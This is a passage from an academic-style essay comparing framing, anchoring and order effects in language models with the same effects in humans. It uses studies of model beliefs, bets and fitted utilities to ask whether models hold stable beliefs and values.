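Holding models and people to the same standard also requires a comparable human measurement, but the best-known one doesn't measure how many people change their answer when the wording changes. Its 1981 shares for the sure option, 72% and 22%, come from two different groups of students. If each student would give a fixed answer to each wording, there are four types of student, and many mixtures of them would produce the published shares. The table shows the mixtures with the fewest and the most students who would switch.

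| Type of student | Fewest switchers | Most switchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option under both wordings | 22% | 0% |
| Gamble under both wordings | 28% | 6% |
| Sure option under "saved", gamble under "die" | 50% | 72% |
| Gamble under "saved", sure option under "die" | 0% | 22% |
| **Total who switch** | **50%** | **94%** |

At least half of the students must switch, because those who move from the sure option to the gamble must outnumber those who move the other way by 50 percentage points. Up to half could be wholly invariant, but we can't tell from the experiment how many are.

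Suppose a single model takes the sure option in 72% of runs under "saved" and 22% under "die". If all the runs come from the same respondent, the gap is a 50-point shift in that model's probability of choosing the sure option, and no half of the sample is unaffected by the framing.

With the same frame gap, the model looks less consistent than the students on one measure and more consistent on another. If we put each wording to the model once, its two answers will differ 62% of the time (0.72 × 0.78 + 0.28 × 0.22), compared with the 50% of students who switch in the first mixture. But the model's answers also vary when the wording stays the same. Two answers to the "saved" version will differ 40% of the time (2 × 0.72 × 0.28), and two answers to the "die" version 34% of the time (2 × 0.22 × 0.78), for an average of 37%. Changing the wording therefore adds only 25 points of disagreement, which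 is the square of the frame gap (0.5²). In the first mixture it adds 50 points, because those students always give the same answer to the same wording.

Real people probably aren't as fixed as the table assumes. If every student also had a 72% chance of taking the sure option under "saved" and a 22% chance under "die", each of them would be just like the model. Data with only one answer per person are compatible with this too.

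### Are repeated runs a crowd?

A defender of models can reply that 100 runs resemble 100 people more than one person answering 100 times, because a model has learned from the writing of many people and each run might take on a somewhat different character. Smolin and Wilder provide some evidence that runs can diverge like this. They had two models reason several times about the same case and collected several probability estimates after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates was between lines of reasoning, so a run that has started to reason in one direction behaves a little like a separate respondent.

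Assigning a model a character can make an even larger difference. In the independent preprint *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested an open model from OpenAI on the disease problem. When the prompt identified the task as a framing study, the model had a frame gap of 62 points in the usual human direction. Adding a sentence that described the model as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others produced a gap of 32 points in the opposite direction. Bose warns that this may show only that the model follows instructions. Even so, it means that a frame gap can be specific to the role a model is given.

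Without assigned roles, however, runs of one model can be much more alike than people are. Bose found this when trying to reproduce the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Each run stated a preference and estimated how many others would agree, and Bose compared the estimates with the other runs' choices. The runs underestimated agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 points. They tended to predict modest majorities, as would be sensible for a group of people, but the actual majorities among the runs were far more lopsided, which Bose calls "population collapse".

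A frame gap still needs explaining even if the runs are a crowd of different characters. If each run drew a character at random from the same crowd and no character reacted to the wording, the shares under the two wordings would be equal apart from chance. A 50-point gap means either that at least half of the characters react to the wording or that the wording changes which characters appear. In the second case, the model's answers could shift even if every character's answers stayed the same. This couldn't have happened in 1981, because rewording the question didn't change who took part.

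### What a fair test needs

For a fair comparison, researchers need to ask the same people both versions of a question, far enough apart that they don't just repeat their first answer. They should also ask those people one version twice. Researchers can then subtract the rate at which people change their answer to an identical question from the rate at which they change it between versions, as in the calculation for the model.

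Researchers can run a cleaner version of this test on a model than on a person. They can start a conversation in which the model takes on a character or begins to reason, copy it, and continue one copy with "saved" and the other with "die". Neither copy has a record of the other's question, whereas a person who has seen both wordings may notice that they are equivalent and answer consistently for that reason. If the answers differ much more between these copies than between two copies given the same wording, the character itself is sensitive to framing. If they don't, but the two wordings do produce different answers when each is used in a new conversation, the wording is probably changing which character appears.

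People and models should also get the same wording, instructions and answer options. Lampinen's result shows that a few practice examples given to only one group can reverse a comparison. Even then, the two groups may not have the same information. The disease problem is new to many people, while a model's training data probably included it and the usual results. Newly written scenarios would reduce this difference.

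Time to think matters for the same reason. Millière and Rathkopf cite evidence that a model can fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can write out its reasoning first. A student with a questionnaire can reread the question and notice that saving 200 people out of 600 means losing 400. A model that must reply with a single letter is more like a student with a few seconds to answer, while a reasoning model that works through several pages first is more like a student with paper and an hour to spare.

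## The case for testing prediction across framings instead of sameness of answers

The stricter view and the same-standard view set different limits on how much a model's answers may change with the wording. Under the prediction view, the test is whether the changes follow a pattern. Suppose a builder quotes his clients two weeks for a job and tells his crew to expect three. If his quotes are always about two-thirds of what he tells his crew, anyone who knows his habit can work out one figure from the other, and we would say he has a settled opinion about how long the job will take. We probably wouldn't say that if the two figures were unrelated.

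### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

The view comes from interpretationism, a position in the philosophy of mind that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) associates with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett wrote that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Lederman (2025), whose definition Smolin and Wilder start from, make good prediction both necessary and sufficient. On their definition, what a system is made of matters only if it affects what the system does. Interpretationism is close to the view that beliefs are dispositions to act, but unlike Schwitzgebel's version of that view, it gives feelings such as surprise no role of their own.

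Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to models that coin a new name and use it to refer to something. They argue that this behaviour is easier to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model than by describing the model's implementation. They conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true, and accepts that it counts such cases as evidence of attitudes, should become more confident that models have attitudes.

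The definition doesn't specify how rational the system must be, or how good the predictions must be beyond Goldstein and Lederman's phrase "sufficiently well". A fully rational agent would have no framing effects, but the prediction view doesn't require full rationality. It lets an observer combine a stable belief or preference with a regular distortion for each wording, much as prospect theory combines one way of valuing lives with two reference points.

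### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder don't try to settle whether interpretationism is true. They test whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can predict how a model answers many different prompts about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Medicine.** The model reads a patient's profile from an American health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
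- **A game.** The model reads a partial transcript of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf.
- **Science.** The model reads about two conditions of a social science experiment and judges whether the first produced a higher average result.

Nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, answered 16 prompts about every case. For the patients, the prompts were:

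| Type of prompt | Number | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | Give the probability of disease as a number from 0 to 1 |
| Rough probability | 2 | Choose from five phrases ("very unlikely" to "very likely") or five ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least a stated figure |
| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that the patient has the disease |
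| Cost of errors | 4 | Screen or not, given how much worse a missed case is than a needless screening |

The last three types form matched triplets. In one triplet, the first version has the model screen if the probability of disease, p, is at least 33.3%. In the second, it can take a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. In the third, a missed case counts as twice as bad as a needless screening. The bet gains 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is positive when p is above one-third. The expected loss is 2p without screening and 1 − p with it, so screening is also the better choice above one-third. The other triplets use thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%, with bets at 4:1, 9:1 and 19:1.

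These versions are less strictly equivalent than the "saved" and "die" wordings. They call for the same action only if the respondent goes by average gains and losses, and Smolin and Wilder note that a risk-averse respondent could have a reason to treat bets differently.

For a yes-or-no prompt, they assume that the answers follow this equation:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Here a = 1 means that the model answers yes, for example by recommending screening. The latent state z is the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the patient has the disease. All 16 prompts for a case share the same z. Pr(a = 1 | z) is the probability of a yes given that belief. The logit of a probability p is its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%, negative when p is lower and positive when p is higher.

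Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same from case to case. β is how sharply the answers change with the belief, and α shifts them all towards yes or no. Together they set a threshold, the belief at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and its logit is −α/β. For the numerical probability, Smolin and Wilder assume a model's reports scatter around z itself.

The test has three steps:

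1. Fit α and β for each prompt on some of the cases, setting aside a fifth of the cases for the test.
2. For each test case, estimate z from only some of the model's answers.
3. Use that z to predict the model's other answers to the same case.

Smolin and Wilder predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability judgments, and the judgments from the decisions. They measured success partly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. If a model recommended screening for one patient and not for another, the first should have the higher predicted chance of a recommendation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

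For the best models, a single numerical probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Asking such a model once may therefore be enough to learn what it believes about a case. A stated probability is a poorer guide to what weaker models believe.

Smolin and Wilder compared the thresholds they had fitted with the ones in the instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following its instructions. Weaker models showed framing effects, with different thresholds for equivalent prompts, and often needed a higher probability before they would accept a bet.

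### A predictable contradiction

An invented example shows how a model can contradict itself and remain predictable. Suppose that a model should say yes at beliefs of 33.3% or more, but its fitted threshold is 25% when the prompt states the threshold and 40% when the prompt offers the equivalent bet. Let β be 3 for both prompts. The equation then gives these probabilities of a yes:

| Model's belief that the patient has the disease | Recommends screening (threshold 25%) | Accepts the bet (threshold 40%) | Frame gap |
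|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | under 1% | 3 points |
| 30% | 68% | 21% | 47 points |
| 60% | 99% | 92% | 7 points |

For the patient in the middle row, −α/β for the screening prompt is logit(0.25) = −1.10, so with β = 3, α is 3.30. The logit of the belief is −0.85, and 3.30 − 3 × 0.85 is about 0.75, which gives a 68% probability of recommending screening. The model will usually recommend screening this patient and decline to bet that she has the disease, although the two prompts should get the same answer. But an observer who knows the belief and the two thresholds would have expected both answers. An observer who knows only the thresholds could infer from a yes to screening and a no to the bet that the belief is probably between 25% and 40%.

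The frame gap also depends heavily on which cases researchers test. The model would look nearly invariant if they tested patients like those in the top and bottom rows, and very inconsistent if they tested patients like the one in the middle row. A model that responded more sharply to its beliefs, with β at 10 instead of 3, would be more orderly but look less consistent, because the gap for the middle patient would grow from 47 to 91 points.

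This example assumes that the observer has already studied the model under both framings. Someone who had seen only its screening decisions would expect it to accept the bet at a belief of 30%, and would usually be wrong. To test whether an observer can predict answers under a new framing, Smolin and Wilder used a second equation:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold that the instructions imply, and all three framings share the same α and β. Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation to two framings and used it to predict answers under the third. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered the cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation, even when the domain was also new. For weaker models, predictions for a new framing were much less accurate than predictions for a framing the observer had already seen.

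The success with capable models supports the prediction view less than it first appears to. The second equation gives the same probability of a yes for all three prompts in a triplet, so it can predict how often a model says yes only if the model's framing effects are small. The best models would therefore come close to passing an invariance test too. The two standards produce different results for weaker models, whose answers change with the framing but still rise and fall with the inferred belief. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have degrees of belief, though they don't hold them as probabilities. But the relationship between the beliefs and the answers is weak and noisy, so these models meet the prediction standard only partly, at best.

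### Why the equation can't fit everything

A single number, z, can reproduce any set of answers if we may decode it however we like. We can store thirteen arbitrary yes-or-no answers as the first thirteen binary digits of z, then use a different rule for each prompt to read the matching digit. That z would match the model's answers perfectly, but it wouldn't be a belief about kidney disease or anything else.

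Smolin and Wilder rule this out with several constraints. β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Once z is fixed, the answers to different prompts must be independent, so any connection between them must come from z. The numerical report ties z to the scale of probabilities. Finally, z must predict answers that the observer did not use to estimate it, about cases the observer did not use to fit the equation. Storing answers as digits fails this last test, because one arbitrary digit can't be used to predict the next.

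They also tried two looser versions of the equation. In one, the relationship between belief and answer could bend at several points, as long as it never turned downwards. In the other, each case had two latent numbers instead of one. Neither version predicted noticeably better for the nine models in the three domains, so the added flexibility captured little that the simple equation missed.

The test may also be too easy to pass. A hospital's risk calculator for kidney disease adds up points for age, blood pressure and diabetes. If it also had a few decision rules, one number would predict all its outputs, but few people would say that it believes anything. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator's supposed beliefs predict nothing outside kidney disease, whereas the same equation works for a capable model in medicine, a game and science. But this only shows that breadth matters,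 and three domains of yes-or-no questions are still a small part of what models do. A model that consistently imitates a doctor would also pass. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and deny that they are evidence of belief.

Other philosophers require more than prediction. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out four conditions for an internal representation to count as a belief: it should be accurate, fit with the system's other representations, occur across domains and help guide what the system does. A predictable model whose beliefs were mostly false would fail the first condition but could still pass Smolin and Wilder's test. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

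### Bets that contradict stated beliefs

Older models did badly in a similar test with real forecasting questions. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each model stated its probability for an event, then saw a market probability and had to bet on one side. For example, one question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The market put the chance at 45.4%, so a model that puts it at 55.4% should bet on yes. But no model's bets matched its stated belief more than 79% of the time in any condition, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not.

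Pal and colleagues checked whether the models could bet sensibly by offering them bets on a fair coin at mistaken market odds. Six of the seven always chose the right side. The models' betting against their stated beliefs can't be explained by the market probability changing their minds either. A model that moved from 55% part of the way towards the market's 45% should still bet on yes, but bet less. Random changes of mind could reverse some bets when the belief and the market were close, but they would not make a model bet against its stated belief most of the time.

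The bets themselves were fairly consistent. Each model bet under two goals, one of which called for more cautious stakes, and the directions of its bets under the two goals had a correlation of about 85–90%. Pal and colleagues conclude that the models' actions agree with each other but not with their stated beliefs. An observer might predict some of the bets by assuming the opposite of what the model said. Smolin and Wilder's requirement that β be positive rules this out as success, since it would be strange to say that a model bets on an event because it believes the event is unlikely.

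Smolin and Wilder tested newer models, and their main scores mostly measure whether a model says yes more readily when its belief is stronger. Pal and colleagues compared each belief with a market price that changed from question to question. A model could score well on the first measure and still bet on the wrong side of many prices, so the bets don't refute the newer results. They do show that a stated probability can be a bad guide to what a model will do.

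A model's beliefs could be predictable at any one moment and still respond badly to new evidence. Pal and colleagues also tested this response, which Smolin and Wilder did not. They showed models part of a patient's record, obtained a probability of diabetes, and then revealed the rest. They compared the new probability with the one that Bayes' rule implied from the model's other estimates. The typical discrepancy was about 24 percentage points for Llama, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the new probability predicted the diagnosis worse than the first. The models could answer only with a single letter, and Pal and colleagues calculated the probabilities from how likely each letter was, so models that can reason first may do better.

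### From beliefs to values

The prediction view is convenient to test on beliefs about facts. A model's belief about kidney disease differs from patient to patient, which gives researchers hundreds of values of z. A trait such as caution is supposed to stay the same from case to case, so researchers have to compare different models or vary the choices. In the disease problem, they could change the number of people the sure option saves until the model switches to the gamble, using both the "saved" and "die" wordings. If the switching point under one wording predicted the switching point under the other across many scenarios, the model would have something like the stable attitude to risk that psychologists look for in people whose answers change with the wording.

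Yamin, Tang and colleagues do part of this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then estimate which weighting of the possible errors would best explain the decision. For example, a model that recommends screening when it puts the chance of disease at 10% behaves as if a missed case were at least about nine times as bad as a needless screening.

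The best-known study of models' values is Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models choices between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility, a number for how much the model values an outcome, using this equation:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

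Here μx and μy are the average utilities of outcomes x and y, and σx and σy are the standard deviations of the utilities. Φ converts the result into a probability, which is 50% when the averages are equal. If x's average utility is one unit higher than y's and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, compared with 25% if every choice were a coin toss. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

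Mazeika and colleagues found that some models always chose "A" for certain pairs of outcomes, whichever outcome came first. Treating these answers as indifference made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. A slight bias towards "A" that decides between outcomes the model values almost equally would have the same effect, but either way the inconsistency occurs where the model has little preference.

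They also report that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same across seven languages, different option labels, typos and rephrasings of the question. This is good evidence of robustness, but mostly to neutral changes, such as asking "Which of these choices would you select?" instead of "Which option do you prefer?" We can't infer from it what would happen if the same outcome were described first as lives saved and then as lives lost.

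### Graded outcomes and broken orderings

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that utilities fitted to a fixed set of outcomes are weak evidence of coherent values, and that a better test is whether the values extend to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best. One ladder starts with a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes and ends with the most intense happiness of her life.

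When models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they preferred the better one 97.3% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues then compared every rung with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, reversing the order of the options half the time. A better rung should win at least as often as a worse one against the same alternative. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-rung sequences met this requirement from bottom to top. The scores ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, which lacks the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

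*Incoherent Values?*, the MINT lab's online summary, gives an example in which models choose between human happiness and saving an alligator from death. GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose ordinary happiness over the alligator less often than it chose mild happiness, and the most intense happiness less often than the second most intense. Since models nearly always prefer the better of two levels of happiness when comparing them directly, such reversals can create a cycle. A model may prefer happiness to mild happiness, mild happiness to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to happiness.

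The gap between 97.3% and 59.5% exaggerates the problem, though. Ajayi and colleagues kept only the ladders that another model, GPT-5.5, could order almost perfectly, so high scores in direct comparisons were likely. In the other test, a sequence fails if it dips even once. Each sequence has six steps, so if dips were independent, a model that avoided them at 92% of steps would pass only about 60% of the time (0.92⁶). We can't tell from the study how often people would pass.

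The test also rewards a model whose choices don't change along the ladder. A model that chose the alligator every time would pass, because its choices would never move in the wrong direction. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its win rates were notably flat from the bottom of the ladders to the top, so its score may partly reflect insensitivity to the differences between rungs.

The same data look more favourable to the models when we test prediction. Ajayi and colleagues used the rung and the alternative to predict held-out choices. Their predictions ordered 91.8% of pairs of choices correctly, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the rungs. Even for GLM-4.5 Base, which failed nearly 90% of the strict tests, the figure was 79.4%. Ajayi and colleagues accept that models behave as if they had some latent utility, but call it "inherited distributional regularity" rather than coherent valuing.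 Their reason for caring about coherence is that we can't trust an agent if we can't use its choice in one situation to predict its choice in another. By that criterion, good predictions should count in the models' favour even when a few rungs are out of order.

They are weaker evidence than Smolin and Wilder's results, however. The observer predicted each choice on the happiness ladder after seeing the model make most of the others, including some against the same alternative. This is closer to filling in gaps than to predicting behaviour in a new situation.

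The results also seem to conflict less with those of Mazeika and colleagues than they first appear to. Three outcomes picked at random often differ a lot in value, so small errors rarely create a cycle, whereas neighbouring rungs differ so little that a small error can reverse their order. But the results do conflict on model size. Mazeika and colleagues found more coherence in larger models, while GPT-5.4 Mini passed the ladder test more often than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 points but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

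Evidence that fitted values predict behaviour in ordinary conversations is weaker still. *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a note on the Alignment Forum, ranked values using data from 43,960 chat questions, each of which gave a model a chance to express two values. The rankings sometimes predicted what a model did in a separate set of situations, but not consistently.

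## How well human dispositions survive framing, anchoring and order effects

All three views of what standard models should meet depend on how consistent people are. The 1981 experiment measures this poorly because its 50-point gap between frames is unusually large and each student saw only one wording.

### How large the effects are

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, ran the same set of classic experiments on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them from the United States. They report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, or as a converted equivalent for choices between two options. The framing effect in the disease problem was 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original experiment.

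*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) converts a d of 0.60 to a correlation of about 0.28. In a group that is evenly divided overall, this is like 64% choosing the sure option under "saved" and 36% under "die". That gap of 28 points is a little over half the gap from 1981.

The table applies similar conversions to other effects that Klein and colleagues measured. The percentages are illustrative rather than observed, and they assume an even split for the choices and a bell curve for the estimates.

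| Effect | People | d | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: "saved" or "die" | 6,271 | 0.60 | 64% choosing the sure option under one wording and 36% under the other |
| Order: two questions about foreign reporters | 6,276 | 0.30 | 57% willing to admit the reporters in one order and 43% in the other |
| Anchoring: distance from San Francisco to New York | 5,362 | 1.17 | The average estimate after a high number exceeding 88% of the estimates after a low one |
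| Anchoring: babies born per day in the United States | 5,609 | 2.42 | The average estimate after a high number exceeding 99% of the estimates after a low one |

The order effect comes from a pair of questions about whether another country, such as North Korea, should admit reporters from the respondent's country, and whether the respondent's country should admit reporters from the other country. People are more willing to admit the foreign reporters if they have just answered the question about their own reporters.

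These effects occur in many groups of people. Anchoring was statistically significant in all 36 samples, and framing in 86% of them. The framing effect varied in size between samples no more than chance would predict, and it was about the same in the laboratory as online.

Other large studies give similar figures for framing. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, with about 30,000 participants, found a d of 0.31. He and Steiger repeated it 20 years later with a correction for unpublished results and found 0.52. A survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries found about 0.61 on a similar scale. A meta-analysis restricted to problems like the disease problem found that 63% of people chose the sure option under gain wording and 41% under loss wording, a frame gap of 22 points.

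In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, Monin and Oppenheimer criticize the project because most of its effects rest on a single scenario, and repeating one problem many times doesn't show that framing matters in general. Kühberger describes a study by DeKay and colleagues that partly answers this criticism. They varied the subject (human lives, money, animals or crops), the numbers, the probabilities and the order of the options, and the frame gap still averaged about 26 points.

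The evidence for other kinds of framing is less certain. Piñon and Gambara combined 51 studies in *A meta-analytic review of framming effect* and found an effect size of d = 0.44 for goal framing, which describes either the benefits of doing something or the costs of not doing it. But Kühberger cites several meta-analyses that found very small and mostly insignificant effects. Piñon and Gambara found d = 0.26 for describing a single attribute in positive or negative terms, such as beef as 80% lean or 20% fat.

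A reasonable human benchmark for problems like the disease problem is therefore a frame gap of 20 to 30 points. GPT-4.1's gap of 62 points is fairly close to the 50-point human gap from 1981, but it is more than twice the usual human gap.

By the same reasoning as for the 1981 shares, the smaller gap of 22 points requires only 22% of people to switch, so up to 78% could have settled preferences and give the same answer under either framing.

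### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Framing effects also occur in opinion surveys. In 1941, Donald Rugg published an experiment in which half of an American sample was asked whether the country should "allow" public speeches against democracy and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* reports that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. Klein and colleagues give Rugg's figures as 62% and 46%. Both pairs can be right if Frankovic leaves out people with no opinion, about one in six.

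The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the comparison in the 1970s and reported it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), the standard work on such effects. Later surveys show how much the result depends on the subject:

| Survey (1989) | Question | Would not allow | Would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Marriage between black and white people | 32% | 19% |
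| United States | A speech by an admitted communist | 35% | 34% |

In New Zealand, 13% agreed that the law should allow speeches promoting racism, but 31% disagreed that it should forbid them, a gap of 18 points. Frankovic, who directed surveys for CBS News, writes that double-digit differences of this kind are unusual.

Klein and colleagues report an effect of d = 1.96 for speeches against democracy. In an evenly divided group, this would be like 85% giving the restrictive answer to one question and 15% to the other. That effect is far larger than any in the surveys above, so it would be unwise to use it as a human benchmark.

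Some wording effects also depend on culture. Schuman and Presser found that Americans were more willing to allow a speech against religion if the question included the word "freedom". Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of Replication or Generalization?*, tested this on 23,370 people in the United States and ten other countries. They found the effect again in the United States and four of the others, and attributed the differences to cultural values. A single figure for this effect in humans would therefore be misleading, even though the framing effect in the disease problem seems to be about the same size in many places.

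### Expertise is no protection

A defender of the stricter view might say that survey respondents haven't thought about the subject, and that philosophers who specialise in ethics should give steadier judgments because they have thought about moral dilemmas for years. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) by comparing professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities.

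Some of the scenarios were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In one version the rescuer diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in another the rescuer pushes a man into its path. Many people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man. People who judged the pushing case first were more likely to rate the two cases the same.

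The order of the cases affected philosophers' verdicts on them about as much as it affected those of the other two groups. It also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, such as the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing harm as a side effect can be acceptable when causing it as a means is not.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this up in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), using trolley cases and a version of the disease problem. Philosophers again showed substantial order and framing effects, no smaller than those of other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who knew about framing effects, or who reported expertise on these issues, were just as susceptible.

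Reordering two scenarios can shift moral philosophers' ratings of them, which is awkward for anyone who treats framing invariance as a condition for having a view at all. Moral philosophers publish positions, argue for them consistently and teach them for decades. It would be strange to say that they have no moral views, though less strange to say that their verdict on a particular trolley case isn't settled.

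### The same person under both wordings

Stanovich and West gave the same students both versions of a problem in *Individual Differences in Framing and Conjunction Effects* (1998). Many gave the same answer both times, and those who did tended to score higher on tests of cognitive ability. But when Stanovich and West later gave each student only one version, cognitive ability made little difference to the size of the framing effect.

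LeBoeuf and Shafir found a similar pattern in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (2003). People who enjoyed effortful thinking more were more consistent when they saw both versions of a problem, but the first version they saw swayed them as much as it swayed anyone else.

The likely explanation is that careful thinkers notice the second problem is the first one reworded and repeat their answer. They are good at being consistent once they see that it matters, but this doesn't mean they had a settled preference all along. This may also be why Kühberger finds no consistent link between thinking styles and framing effects, since many of the studies he reviews give each person only one version of the problem.

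A model that gets each version of a question in a fresh conversation cannot compare the versions, so the fairest human comparison is with people who see only one version or who see the two far apart.

Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff used the second approach in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007). They gave adults a series of problems in one wording and later, after other tasks, the same problems in another wording. People whose answers changed less scored higher for resistance to framing. The researchers combined this score with others, such as resistance to sunk costs, into a measure of decision-making competence. People who scored higher on the combined measure reported fewer bad outcomes in life, even after controlling for cognitive ability.

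Resistance to framing is itself something like a disposition. Some people are consistently more susceptible than others, which would be hard to explain if changes in their answers were only noise. But the life outcomes were linked to the combined measure, so they are weaker evidence about framing alone.

### Traits behind unsteady answers

A large framing effect can leave the differences between people intact. In the invented example below, the change in wording shifts everyone's log odds of choosing the sure option by the same amount. For an average person, this shift is enough to produce the gap between frames usually seen in humans.

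| Person | Chooses the sure option under "saved" | Under "die" | Frame gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 89% | 72% | 17 points |
| Average | 64% | 36% | 28 points |
| Bold | 28% | 11% | 17 points |

Wording affects all three people, but the cautious person is more likely to play safe under the "die" wording than the average person is under the "saved" wording. An observer who knows which wording each person saw can easily compare them. If people differed much less in caution, the same wording effect would outweigh the trait, and a bold person under "saved" would look more cautious than a cautious person under "die". How well the trait survives framing therefore depends on how much people differ in caution and whether those differences last.

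Frey, Pedroni and colleagues addressed this for attitudes to risk in *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017). They gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of three kinds:

- questionnaires about how willing people are to take risks
- tasks in which people make risky choices, often for money
- reports of how often people do risky things, such as smoking

The questionnaires and tasks used to measure risk preference correlated only weakly, so someone who calls herself a risk-taker may well choose cautiously in a laboratory gamble. This means that either risk preference is not one simple quantity or some of the measures do not capture it well.

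Even so, Frey and colleagues found a general factor of risk preference, a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of what related measures have in common. It was based mostly on the questionnaires but also extended to the reports of risky activities. It was highly stable among 109 people who took the tests again six months later.

Combining many measures helps because their separate errors partly cancel. If k answers have an average correlation of r with each other, the reliability of their total is:

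kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If a single answer has a reliability of only 0.2, it is close to useless for judging an individual. But the total of 20 such answers has a reliability of about 0.83, which is as good as an established questionnaire. A choice in the disease problem is a single answer, so it can change with the framing even when the person has a stable attitude to risk.

A sceptic can reply that the stable part of human risk preference is mostly what people say about themselves. Reports of smoking and other activities are also self-descriptions, and people may just have a consistent picture of themselves as bold or careful. Critics raise the same objection when a model answers a personality questionnaire consistently. The human evidence is stronger because smoking is behaviour that other people can observe. But people's self-reports are only weakly linked to their choices in laboratory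 tasks, so human risk preference would fail the kind of test some critics set for models, which requires self-reports to match choices.

Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda offer a different account of how a disposition can persist while behaviour changes. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), they argue that personality consists partly of stable patterns of variation, of the form "if this happens, then she does that". Two children might be equally aggressive on average, but one lashes out when his peers tease him and the other when an adult tells him off. They draw on detailed observations of children at a summer camp, who tended to keep their own patterns when the same kinds of situation recurred.

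Looking only at averages would treat this variation as noise and miss much of what distinguishes the two children. This is good evidence for the prediction view, on which a change of behaviour can be part of a disposition. But the children were responding to different events, teasing and a telling-off, whereas "saved" and "die" describe the same event. The camp observations therefore show that people can vary in an orderly way between situations, but not whether each person has a stable pattern of responses to equivalent wordings. Measures of individual differences in resistance to framing are more relevant evidence, though they record how much people's responses change and not the pattern of those changes.

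### Answers made up on the spot

Some psychologists and political scientists are more sceptical about people. Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), argues that people often have no preference ready to report, and build one when asked from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. The best evidence is preference reversal, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down. If they were using a stored ranking, choosing and pricing should give the same order.

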